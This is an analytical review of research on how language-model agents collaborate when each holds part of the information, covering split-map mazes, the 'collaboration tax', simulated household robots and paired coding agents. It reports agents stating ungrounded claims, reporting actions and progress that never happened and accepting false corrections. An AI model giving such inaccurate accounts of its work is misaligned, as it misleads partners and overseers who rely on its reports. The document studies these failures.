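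Davidson and colleagues used language models to label disagreements in a sample of about 2,600 games, and found them in roughly half. Pairs of copies of the same model were less likely to disagree than pairs of different models. Games opened by a weaker model also seemed to contain fewer disagreements, though this difference could be due to chance. A lack of disagreement is weak evidence that two agents understand each other, because some agents accept whatever they are told.

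### Opening messages and relay inference

The first message often determined how a pair would work together. When o3 opened, it said that row 0 and column 0 were at the top left, listed all 36 squares with their coordinates, and marked the ones it could not see. It then asked what was in the hidden squares, especially the two next to the start, asked where its partner was, and specified the format (row, column). GPT-4.1 Mini opened by explaining the symbols on the map and noting that it could move right to an open square or down to a hidden one. It asked what its partner saw nearby, but gave no coordinates and did not share its map.

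o3 and GPT-4.1 Mini can each solve these mazes alone. Paired together, they scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 Mini did. In a sample game where GPT-4.1 Mini wrote first, it began by suggesting a move right. o3 agreed, proposed a coordinate system, noted that the top row was clear as far as a wall at column 5, and suggested moving right again. It did not list its whole map, though it had done so when it wrote first. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a strong model imitating the style of a weak one.

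They tested how much the opening matters with a method they call *relay inference*. Two agents exchanged the first two, four, six or eight messages, then a different model replaced one of them and continued from the existing transcript. They ran at least 100 games for each pair of models and each point of replacement.

In one version, o3 opened, GPT-4.1 Mini replied, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 Mini then replaced o3 for the rest of the game. Two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini score 0.39 on their own, compared with 0.77 when o3 opens and stays. A single opening message from o3 closed much of that gap. It had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scores 0.36 with a copy of itself. In the reverse version, two weak agents began and o3 later replaced one of them, but it struggled to improve the result once the weak agents had exchanged four messages.

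o3 saw only half the maze when it wrote its opening message, so it could not have handed over a complete solution. But it did hand over its half of the map. Its partner then had both halves, which is the same information that a lone agent gets in the second baseline, and could plan the whole route itself. The benefit may therefore have come from the coordinate system, from the map, or from both. One could separate them by opening some games with a message that only fixes the coordinates, and others with one that lists the squares without explaining the numbering.

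The advantage of letting the stronger model go first may not extend to other tasks. Sun and colleagues, whose larger study is described below, paired the weak GPT-4.1 Nano with three strong models on a mixture of 32 tasks. With GPT-5 as the partner, the average score was 0.756 when Nano went first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. With the other two partners, the order changed the score by 0.01 or less.

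### Stating probabilities instead of moves

When an agent says only "go right", its partner can't tell whether it has seen an open square or is guessing. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents do better if they tell each other how likely each move is to be correct.

An example with the same structure as one of theirs shows why this could help. A bridge is safe unless two river gauges both read high. Alice sees one gauge and Bob sees the other. Both read high 22 per cent of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 26 per cent of the time. If Alice's gauge reads low, the bridge is safe. If it reads high, the probability that the bridge is safe is 26/48, or 54 per cent, so she recommends crossing either way. Bob therefore learns nothing from her recommendation. He reasons the same way from his own gauge, so they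 cross a dangerous bridge 22 per cent of the time. If Alice instead gives the probability that the bridge is safe, either 100 or 54 per cent, Bob can tell what her gauge reads and always choose correctly.

This works only if the stated probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that moves an agent rates at 70 per cent are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues tested it on mazes like those of Davidson and colleagues, with four possible moves at each step and four rounds of messages. Small networks trained for the task did better when they exchanged probabilities, and improved from round to round. Ready-made language models mostly did not benefit. Stating probabilities worked no better than stating moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, and helped GPT-4.1 Mini only a little.

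Shi and colleagues then corrected the stated probabilities. They used 100 mazes with known answers to learn how each model's probabilities related to the truth, given what its partner had just said, and passed on the corrected probabilities instead. On 30 new mazes, the average success rate after four rounds was at least twice as high with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

Much of that gain may have little to do with communication. The route in these mazes runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97 per cent of the time. A rule that simply overrode any preference for up or left helped GPT-5.4 Nano about as much as the full correction did. For GPT-5, the full correction helped slightly more than the rule, which suggests that the correction conveyed more than the general direction of the route.

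When agents instead received each other's full written answers, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 Nano alone solves more than 85 per cent of them with the full map. Two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini had also solved very few mazes in free conversation, only 1 per cent, and their score of 0.39 reflects partial credit.

Exchanging probabilities also avoids the problem the two Grok 3 agents had, because "down" and "right" mean the same to both sides and nobody has to name a square. Calibrated probabilities do not help when agents must first agree on what they are talking about. They could have helped with A's other mistake, though, since reporting a hidden square as 50 per cent likely to be open is less misleading than listing it as open.

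### The collaboration tax

One kind of maze can't show whether agents have a general problem with joint work or a particular one with coordinates. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, applied the same design to 32 tasks and 11 models. For a model M and a task T, they define the tax as

tax(M, T) = solo score − paired score

The solo score is M's average when it has all the information, and the paired score is the average for two copies of M with half the information each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average covers 50 attempts. Dividing the tax by the solo score gives the share of its solo performance that M loses by working in a pair.

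There are three types of task. In spatial tasks, such as mazes and street maps with one-way roads, the agents have to agree on how to describe positions. Relational tasks involve networks and family trees. For example, each agent knows some of the parents, and together they must work out who is whose ancestor. In constraint tasks, the agents fit items together under rules, such as scheduling meetings when each agent knows the availability of half the participants.

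| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, full information | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves side by side | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Average share of solo score lost in pairs | 44% | 24% | 15% |

A lone agent loses at most 0.05 when it has to merge the two halves. The rest of the loss, 80 to 86 per cent of the total, appears only when the halves belong to different agents. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the models can do the reasoning alone but fail to do it jointly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* also reports a "coordination gap" between pairs of coding agents.

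All 11 models lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks. Some of this ordering may come from the scoring. A path earns credit only up to its first invalid step, so an early misunderstanding can lose nearly all the credit, whereas a wrong answer about one ancestor loses only the credit for that answer. The spatial tasks were also the hardest for a lone agent.

Weaker models lost more when working in pairs, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score. Across all tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.945 and 0.869. On constraint tasks, however, pairs of Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than a single agent.

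After answering, the lone agent is told to review its solution and may revise it, an advantage the pair doesn't get. Sun and colleagues found that this review added nothing to GPT-5's solo score but raised Sonnet 4.5's from 0.899 to 0.945, mostly because Sonnet retraced its routes and removed invalid detours. Without the review, Sonnet's lower solo score would reduce its tax from 0.076 to 0.030, contrary to Sun and colleagues' statement that dropping the review would, if anything, widen the tax.

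Mixed pairs scored closer to the stronger model's level than to the weaker one's. Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Nano scored 0.352. Sonnet paired with Nano scored 0.73, above the midpoint of 0.61. Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairs, all with Nano as the weaker model.

### Four stages at which a shared model fails to form

To find out where conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed attempts without suggesting any categories. They sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters by the similarity of their wording, then grouped the clusters by hand into four stages based on Clark and Brennan's account of grounding.

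The first category is *ungrounded claims*, in which an agent states something that neither half of the information supports and its partner builds on it. In one game with a street map, a Sonnet 4.5 agent announced a combined map before its partner had shared anything usable. The agent had swapped rows and columns, as in the Grok 3 exchange, so six of the walls it listed were in the wrong place. For example, it put walls at (1, 3) and (4, 2) that its own map showed at (3, 1) and (2, 4). The start and goal again lay on the diagonal. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and they shaped the final route.

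These walls, which Sun and colleagues call fabricated, are real walls read under the wrong convention. To correct the error, an agent has to discard an invented wall, but it can recover a transposed one by swapping two numbers. The label "fabricated" covers both, so readers can't tell from it how often pairs invent facts and how often they misread each other's notation.

The next stage is *unasked questions*. Two GPT-4o Mini agents had six clues each to a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. They took turns announcing one clue at a time and drew conclusions as they went. Neither asked for a particular fact, such as what the Spanish resident drinks, and they declared the puzzle finished after seven messages with one of twelve entries correct. Each agent guessed the facts it lacked, so their different information led to mismatched beliefs.

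At the third stage, the agents have *views that they never combine*. In the example, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro exchange four messages in a seven-by-seven maze. The first agent gives its position, proposes moving right to (0, 1), and asks what its partner sees. The partner only repeats the move. The first agent agrees and asks what the partner sees after moving, and the partner answers "ACTI!", which ends the game. They score 0.083, or one twelfth, which would be one valid step on a twelve-step route.

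The first agent asked about the other map twice and got no answer either time, though the partner repeated the proposed move, which suggests that it understood the proposal. Neither agent wrote down any squares from the second map, so the pair never had a picture of the maze that could be right or wrong. The final message is harder to explain. The partner may have believed that they had reached the goal, or it may have taken "ACTI!" to mean something like "go". The second reading is possible under the instructions that Davidson and colleagues used, where "ACTI" is also the name of the game. If the partner did read it that way, it also had a false belief about the rules.

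The last stage is *answers accepted without rechecking*. In a maze drawn as a floor plan, two DeepSeek agents did the earlier steps well. One asked where the goal was, and the other printed a combined map. The second agent then proposed a route through (3, 4) and described that square as open, although its own combined map, a few lines above, showed a wall there. It ended the game in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

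The judge found problems at two or more of these stages in 67 per cent of failed attempts, and at none of them in 13 per cent. Failures to combine views always occurred alongside another problem, while unasked questions were the only problem in 14 per cent of failed attempts. Four experts labelled 100 of the conversations to check the judge. Its agreement with their majority view had a kappa of about 0.7 for each of the first three stages and 0.51 for rechecking, so most of these labels are more reliable than the mismatch label in the Stanford game. The experts agreed least with one another about which claims were ungrounded (kappa 0.40).

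### What a four-part prompt recovers

Sun and colleagues then added four rules to the agents' instructions, one for each stage:

- Give the source of every figure, either one's own view or a numbered message from the partner, and keep assumptions out of the final answer.
- Ask the partner one specific question in the second message.
- Begin the message before any final proposal with a summary of both views and what follows from them.
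- Do not end the game until the other agent has reworked the answer step by step. "I agree" is not enough.

With all four rules, pairs recovered 38 per cent of the tax on average, with a margin of error of ±14 points. Sun and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the share of the tax recovered in each case.

| Rule removed | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All tasks |
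|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Give sources | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Ask a question | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Combine views | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Recheck the answer | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that each family of tasks has its own bottleneck: rechecking for spatial tasks, sources for relational tasks and questions for constraint tasks. The results support the claim about spatial tasks best. For relational tasks, removing the rule about rechecking hurt performance almost as much as removing the rule about sources. For constraint tasks, it hurt performance almost as much as removing the rule about questions. The margins of error are also wide, at 38 points for relational tasks with all four rules. A simpler reading is that rechecking matters in all three families, and the other rules matter more in some than in others.

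The lone agent had been told to recheck from the start, but the pair had not. Some of the improvement from the prompt may therefore come from giving the pair an instruction the lone agent already had. That would still be useful to people who design such systems, but it would mean that misunderstanding caused less of the pair's original shortfall.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The average score rises by 0.079 in the main results, but by about half as much in another comparison over 31 tasks, from 0.402 to 0.439. That starting score is far below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so weaker models probably dominated the comparison. It is unclear how much the prompt helps a pair of strong models.

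### Whether the features of a conversation cause failure

Successful pairs gave sources, asked questions, combined their views and rechecked more often than failed ones. Strong models may do these things more and also read maps better, which could explain their success. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mazes. They scored each pair on whether the agents agreed on the start and the goal, shared their maps and merged them, and this score correlated with progress at 0.69 across 53 pairings.

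Davidson and colleagues tried to adjust for model strength, maze difficulty and message length. Pairs with better grounding still did better, and grounding seemed to make planning worthwhile. Planning more than three moves ahead did not help pairs with a grounding score of zero, but added about 0.24 to the progress of pairs with a perfect score. This makes sense, since an agent that plans a whole route from half a map is guessing. The researchers nevertheless warn against treating the result as causal, and calculate that a moderately strong unmeasured factor could account for the part of the effect that comes through planning.

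Failure can also make a conversation longer, because pairs that have lost track of their position keep talking. In the study by Sun and colleagues, about 4 per cent of conversations hit the limit of 50 exchanges. These scored 0.24 on average, compared with 0.64 for those that ended normally. Cutting long conversations short would not have helped, because their length was a result of the failure.

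The experiment with the four rules gives better evidence because the researchers changed the instructions and compared the results. Failing to combine views predicted a high tax better than failing at any of the other three stages, but removing the rule about combining views hardly changed the outcome. This casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that the failure to combine views causes the high tax. Agents that ask questions and recheck answers may combine their views without being told to, or the failure may be a sign that a conversation has already gone wrong.

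The rules could also have helped by making the agents write more. Conversations with all four rules had fewer messages, 15.9 instead of 18.2, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that extra talk does not explain the gain. But the amount of text rose by 43 per cent, and language models often do better when they write out more of their reasoning. Telling agents to write equally long messages, without mentioning sources, questions or checks, would show how much of the gain comes from length.

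Someone who only wants to detect trouble can use a symptom as a warning whether or not it is a cause. Sun and colleagues predicted the tax from simple features such as message length, the frequency of words of agreement and disagreement, and how much of its information each agent disclosed. On tasks not used to fit it, their formula explained about 48 per cent of the variation, and it worked nearly as well for mixed pairs. However, the formula also included the identity of the model and the family of the task, and the largest coefficients that raised the predicted tax were those for the weakest models. For a model not used to fit it, the formula could rank the tasks but not predict the size of the loss.

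It also predicts averages over 50 conversations and does not identify which conversation is going wrong. In the Grok 3 exchange, the agents described their maps in detail, reviewed the combined information and politely agreed on a move. A monitor that checked only for disclosure and agreement would not have flagged it.

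## Simulated household and navigation agents: when talking makes beliefs less accurate

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) measured agents' beliefs more directly than by inferring them from transcripts and scores. They had pairs of simulated robots do housework, logged every object each robot had seen or heard about from its partner, and compared the two lists. When the robots could talk, their lists had less in common and they finished fewer tasks.

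### The household tasks

The tasks come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in simulated homes, and are of four types. In some, agents can do the steps in any order, such as taking the dirty plates to the sink. Others specify where things must go, specify what must happen first, or include an action that only one agent can perform. A program turns each task into a list of conditions, such as "the cup is on the table", and the pair succeeds only if it meets them all. Pairs of people succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Two language-model agents took longer than one, averaging 3,295 simulator steps against 2,519, partly because they repeated each other's work.

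In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's version, one agent controls a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. Both can fetch and carry, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. They start in different rooms, and each builds a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. An object in a closed cupboard is missing from an agent's map until the agent sees inside. Both agents have the same goal, so their preferences don't conflict.

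The researchers compared silence with two ways of talking. In the first, an agent that writes to its partner gives up its action for that turn. In the second, every reply contains an action and may also contain a message. They tested each way with two prompts, one telling agents to write sparingly and one encouraging them to write more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played under all five conditions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played under three. The models all date from 2024.

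### Measuring the overlap between beliefs

Let V₀ and V₁ be the sets of things that the two agents have seen. The belief sets B₀ and B₁ also include everything that the partner has mentioned. The overlap between beliefs is the number of things in both sets divided by the number in either:

belief overlap = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

The same formula applied to V₀ and V₁ gives the overlap between what the agents have seen. The *alignment gap* is the belief overlap minus this figure. It measures what the messages added and is zero for silent agents.

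Suppose both agents have seen a table and a shelf, only the robot has seen a cup, and only the humanoid has seen a lamp. Both have seen two of the four objects, an overlap of 0.5. If the robot mentions the cup, the humanoid adds it to its set, the belief overlap rises to 3/4, and the gap is +0.25. If the robot then mentions a kettle, a tray and a vase that neither has seen, the humanoid adds those too. The belief overlap falls to 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than before the robot spoke, and the gap falls to −0.07.

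### Less duplication, fewer finished tasks

The table gives Sonnet's results. "Identical actions" is the paper's measure of conflict. It is how often the agents choose the same action on the same target, as a share of the moments when both choose a new action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Identical actions | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed messages, used sparingly | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
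| Costed messages, encouraged | 47.1% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages, used sparingly | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

When messages carried a penalty, Haiku's success rate fell by 37 percentage points and its rate of identical actions fell by 60. Mistral Large's success rate fell by 5 points and its rate of identical actions fell by 41.

The sample size is unclear. The researchers chose 100 tasks and dropped 20 that did not run to an end in at least one talking condition, which leaves 80. But Sonnet's 70.6 per cent success rate for silent pairs is not possible with 80 tasks. The only total up to 100 that fits all five of Sonnet's rates is 51, with 36 successes for silent pairs and 27 for pairs with sparing, costed messages. The paper also reports that the drop in success is statistically significant for every model, but Mistral Large's 5-point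 drop would be four tasks out of 80, which is too few for significance even if all four changed from success to failure.

Agents can do worse when they stop getting in each other's way. If two agents both set off to fetch the same cup, they waste effort, but the cup still arrives. Once they divide the work, each depends on the other's account of what is done, and if that account is wrong, part of the job may never get done. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, found a similar trade-off between agents that exchanged no messages. They told agents on the same benchmark to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own. Success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, although wasted effort also fell in 11. The researchers suggest that agents skipped jobs they wrongly expected the partner to handle.

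### What the messages added to the agents' beliefs

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used a program to search the messages for the simulator's exact object names, such as toy_food_1. It found 511 mentions in the condition with sparing, costed messages. In 337 of them, or 66 per cent, neither agent had yet seen the object. Only 59, about one in nine, were of an object that the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Both agents had already seen the object in 110 cases, and only the receiver had in 5.

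| Condition | Overlap in what agents saw | Overlap in beliefs | Alignment gap | Gap without unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Costed, sparingly | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Free, sparingly | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The researchers conclude that accurate messages brought the agents' beliefs together and that references to unseen objects cancelled the gain. With costed messages, the gap was positive early in the task and turned negative as unseen objects accumulated. (In the last row, the two overlaps imply a gap of −0.12 rather than the published −0.07.)

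The last column could not have been negative, because mentioning something the sender has seen can raise the overlap but never lower it. The finding is that mentions of unseen objects outweighed the accurate ones in all four conditions. The overlap was also low because the agents had seen less in common. With sparing, costed messages, the overlap in what they had seen fell from 0.92 to 0.67, before the formula counts any message. Some of that fall may be harmless, since agents that divide the house between them will see fewer of the same things.

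An object that neither agent has seen may also be real. Agents often name things they expect to find, and the researchers call this category "hallucinated or forecasted". In one task, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a particular counter and told the humanoid which toy to place beside it. According to the program, neither agent had seen two of the four things named in the message. Yet this pair completed the whole task, while a silent pair met only a third of the conditions.

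The program also missed references in ordinary prose, such as "the lamp". In a check of 60 messages, it caught 73 per cent of the references that a language model found in costed messages, but only 15 per cent in free messages. The smaller gaps for free messages may therefore reflect how the agents wrote rather than better communication. Most of the references the program missed were to things neither agent had seen.

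### How a false belief spread

In another task, the agents had to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot announced that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid reported that it could not find one. At the next step, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in place, while the robot wrote that it could not move the kettle because it did not know where the kettle was. The humanoid then "corrected" the robot, and the robot accepted the correction.

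Each agent had first-hand evidence against the claim but disregarded that evidence because of what the other had said. They then skipped the lamp and the backpack, which they could not find, and the humanoid finally reported putting the kettle on a chair. They met none of the task's conditions. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür state that no electric kettle was present at any step. This is odd, because a silent pair met 83 per cent of the conditions in the same task.

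The claim about the kettle is ungrounded, like those Sun and colleagues found in their split-information tasks. Other games ended too soon. One agent said a stage was complete, its partner agreed, and both stopped with the job unfinished, whereas silent pairs kept working and completed it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür write on their conference poster that agents typically plan around something they haven't seen, confirm progress that never happened, and spread a false belief until they stop.

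Agents also told each other things both already knew. The researchers measured this by taking the share of an agent's mentions that were new to its partner and subtracting the share of everything the agent had seen that would have been new to its partner. For example, if 30 per cent of what the robot has seen would be new to the humanoid, but only 10 per cent of its mentions are, the score is −0.20. The score was −0.085 when messages had a cost and −0.232 when they were free. Agents with free messages sent almost the same status report repeatedly.

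### Agreeing and being right

Once the robot accepted the correction, both agents believed the kettle was in the entryway. A measure of overlap between their beliefs can't detect a false belief they share.

Unseen objects lower the overlap only because the formula adds them to the receiver's set and not to the sender's. If the robot in the cup example believed its own report about the kettle, tray and vase, both sets would contain them and the overlap would be 6/7, or 0.86. That is higher than the 0.75 after the accurate message, even though the agents' beliefs would be less accurate. The simulator has a complete record of each house, so the researchers could also have calculated what share of each agent's beliefs was true.

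The belief sets list objects but not facts about them. An agent that says a cup is in the kitchen adds "cup" and "kitchen" to its partner's set, even if the cup is in the bedroom. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a more detailed record, which includes where things are and what one agent thinks the other believes. The added detail can introduce new errors. In one log, an agent wrote that it would keep exploring the office and carry objects to the bed, and the system recorded a belief that the bed was in the office.

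Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the fall in success to the unseen references, but they did not rerun the tasks without those references. Their comparison across conditions gives this explanation little support, since free messages had the smaller negative gaps and the lower success rates, although the missed references could account for that. *TextCraft* (2026) reports a more direct test in a strategy game where chatting had hurt the strongest team. The researchers edited 16 messages across three games to free the team from a slow plan, and the team then kept pace with its silent rival.

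Szlatincsán and colleagues tested what happens when shared information contains no errors. Whenever two agents were in the same room, the software copied each agent's information about objects to the other. For the three stronger models, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point, but two of them finished about a quarter sooner. The weakest model's success rate fell from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that it could not identify which changes in the house its partner had made, because the shared facts did not include their source. Removing every made-up claim from the agents' messages might therefore stop the harm without making the agents more successful than silent ones.

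Talking does not always reduce success. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, compared silent agents on PARTNR tasks with agents using three existing methods of communication. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 73 per cent of tasks when silent and 65 to 70 per cent when talking. Qwen 3 14B succeeded in 64 per cent when silent and 62 to 70 per cent when talking. Zhou and colleagues then had each model write rules based on its own failures, including a rule to keep an accurate record of where objects are, and trained it on successful games that followed those rules. Qwen's success rose to 74 per cent. The silent agents had no such training, so comparing them with the trained agents favours talking. On different tasks, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that removing communication hurt coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did.

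### Agreement without negotiation

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, studied agents that have very little to tell each other. Between two and six robots have to reach different goals on a 20-by-20 grid, and the team's time is how long the last robot takes to arrive. Every agent gets the full map, the position of every robot and goal, and a table of the distances between them. Each agent ranks the goals, and they exchange these rankings once. If two robots want the same goal, each separately names the robot that should have it. Both see the same distances and receive the same payoff, and both are told that they are copies of the same model.

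In the paper's example, robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. If robot 1 takes G, the team needs eight steps, because robot 2 has to walk to H. If robot 2 takes G, the team needs five. Two agents that work this out will both name robot 2 for G.

The seven models produced 8,511 conflicts in total, and five of the models agreed at the first attempt more than 90 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 12B agreed in 99.0 per cent of its conflicts, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 60.6 per cent. Some 82 per cent of the conflicts involved only two agents, which would agree half the time if they chose at random. All seven models had a shorter average finishing time than a fixed rule that always favours the lowest-numbered robot.

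These agents could agree so often because each could work out the same right answer from the same correct facts. In the household tasks, each agent starts with facts that the other lacks, so the grid result is no reason to prefer silence there. The form of the shared facts also matters. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same problem, removed the distance table but left the map. GPT-4.1's average time rose from 15.1 to 17.7 steps, almost as long as it took when each robot was sent to the nearest free goal.

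Agreement did not guarantee a good result on the grid either. Qwen2.5-VL reached agreement in 95.9 per cent of conflicts, but its initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts as those of Gemma 4 12B. Its teams took 15.4 steps on average, compared with 13.8 for Gemma's.

The task also suits copies of one model, because they succeed by giving the same answer. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies in games without messages. Many did well when both had to choose the same action, but several came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. Housework usually calls for different actions, but copies of Sonnet that didn't talk chose the same one 94 per cent of the time. Agents from different developers can't rely on thinking alike. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that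 such agents struggle to coordinate even in very simple settings, partly because they reason poorly about what their partner believes.

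## Coding agents that build on different assumptions

When two agents write parts of the same program, researchers can check whether their assumptions match by combining the parts and running the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair gets a description of one feature to add and can't see its partner's. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the two in a pair often involve the same stretch of code.

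A feasible joint plan always exists, because the researchers wrote a combined solution for each group of features and confirmed that it passed every test. The agents have no conflict of interest, but each works on its own copy of the code and can't see the other's edits. They can message each other freely, and each message arrives before the partner's next step. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent writes both features.

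| Model | One agent | Two agents, no messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The paper's headline figure for pairs of GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 agents is 25 per cent, roughly half the solo rate. The table uses the paper's detailed counts, which give a slightly higher figure.

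In the version of the paper presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. This suggests that splitting the work does not make the tasks unreasonably hard. Even where each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

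On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this drop would occur even without misunderstanding if each extra agent adds a feature that can fail. If every feature worked 83 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all the features would work in 68.6 per cent of tasks with two agents, 57 per cent with three and 47 per cent with four. The measured rates for three and four agents are lower, so coordination probably got harder too, though the sample is small.

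### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

The messages did help the agents avoid changing the same lines of code. Git, the standard tool for combining code, reports a *merge conflict* when two people have changed the same block of lines. After an ordinary Git merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 20.4 per cent of tasks if they could talk and 13.9 per cent if they couldn't. The researchers then tried a merge that keeps both versions of each conflicting block, followed by a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After these steps, both groups passed 27.9 per cent, so the merging software had removed the advantage of talking.

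Khatua and colleagues distinguish *spatial* coordination, which is agreement on who edits which lines, from *semantic* coordination, which is agreement on what the code should do. The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. When one agent opened with a plan, 29.4 per cent of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers, an average of 32.6 compared with 22.5 for pairs that didn't. But two agents can edit separate lines and still write code that doesn't work together.

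The instructions probably encouraged this focus on location. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide shared files into separate ranges, but not to agree on how the code should behave. The researchers found that refining the prompt brought only marginal gains, but the refinements they describe dealt mostly with vague locations, late coordination and missing status reports. Asking each agent to state its function names, default values and expected results would test whether agents can agree on how the code should behave when asked.

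One failure involved Jinja, a Python tool for filling in templates such as web pages. Its groupby function sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting called case_sensitive, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values and was supposed to default to False. Agent 2 had to add a setting called reverse, which puts the groups in descending order. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

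The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, nearly all about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and in what order. To avoid a merge conflict, Agent 2 included both settings in its own version. It then reported the result, with case_sensitive set to True, to Agent 1, which didn't object.

Suppose a template groups four users, two with "CA" and two with "ca", and doesn't specify the new setting. Agent 1's default produces one group of four, while the default Agent 2 reported produces two groups of two. The agents had agreed to include both settings in the function, but they had different functions in mind, so this is a false agreement.

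Khatua and colleagues write that the agents never discussed the default and that one message giving the exact line of code would have prevented the failure. But they also report that Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match a related function's default, which is False. Both values came up in the conversation, but neither agent compared them. An exact message would have made the difference easier to spot, but one of the agents would still have had to look for it.

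### Hearing a partner's plan without using it

The researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a cause by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist, which the researchers call a failure of *expectation*. In 32 per cent, the failure was one of *commitment*: an agent didn't do what it had promised, as in the broken agreements of the Stanford resource game. In the other 26 per cent, it was one of *communication*: the agents didn't tell each other what they needed to know. In one case, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

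With only 50 cases, the order of the three causes is uncertain. The true share could be from 29 to 56 per cent for expectation and from 16 to 40 per cent for communication. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for ordinary programming errors, even though GPT-5 working alone failed more than half of the tasks. So the percentages are best read as shares of the coordination failures rather than of all failures.

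In the paper's example of an expectation failure, agent A said it would modify a file called prompts.py and call get_global_filters(), a function that B was writing. B replied that it would insert a block named GLOBAL_FILTERS at a particular place in the file. Both plans were explicit, and A understood B's well enough to name B's function. But A then edited the file as though B's code would not be there, contradicting its own message, and the merge failed.

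The separate workspaces suggest how this can happen. A received B's plan only as a message, but every time it opened prompts.py, it saw its own copy, without B's additions. To use the plan, A had to write for the merged version of the file, which did not exist yet.

Another exchange fits this explanation. One agent reported that it had renamed the function edit_file to edit_files, which now took a list of files instead of one. Its partner wrote that it would continue "based on the current state I see", which still contained edit_file. After the merge, the partner's code received a list where it expected a single filename, and the program crashed.

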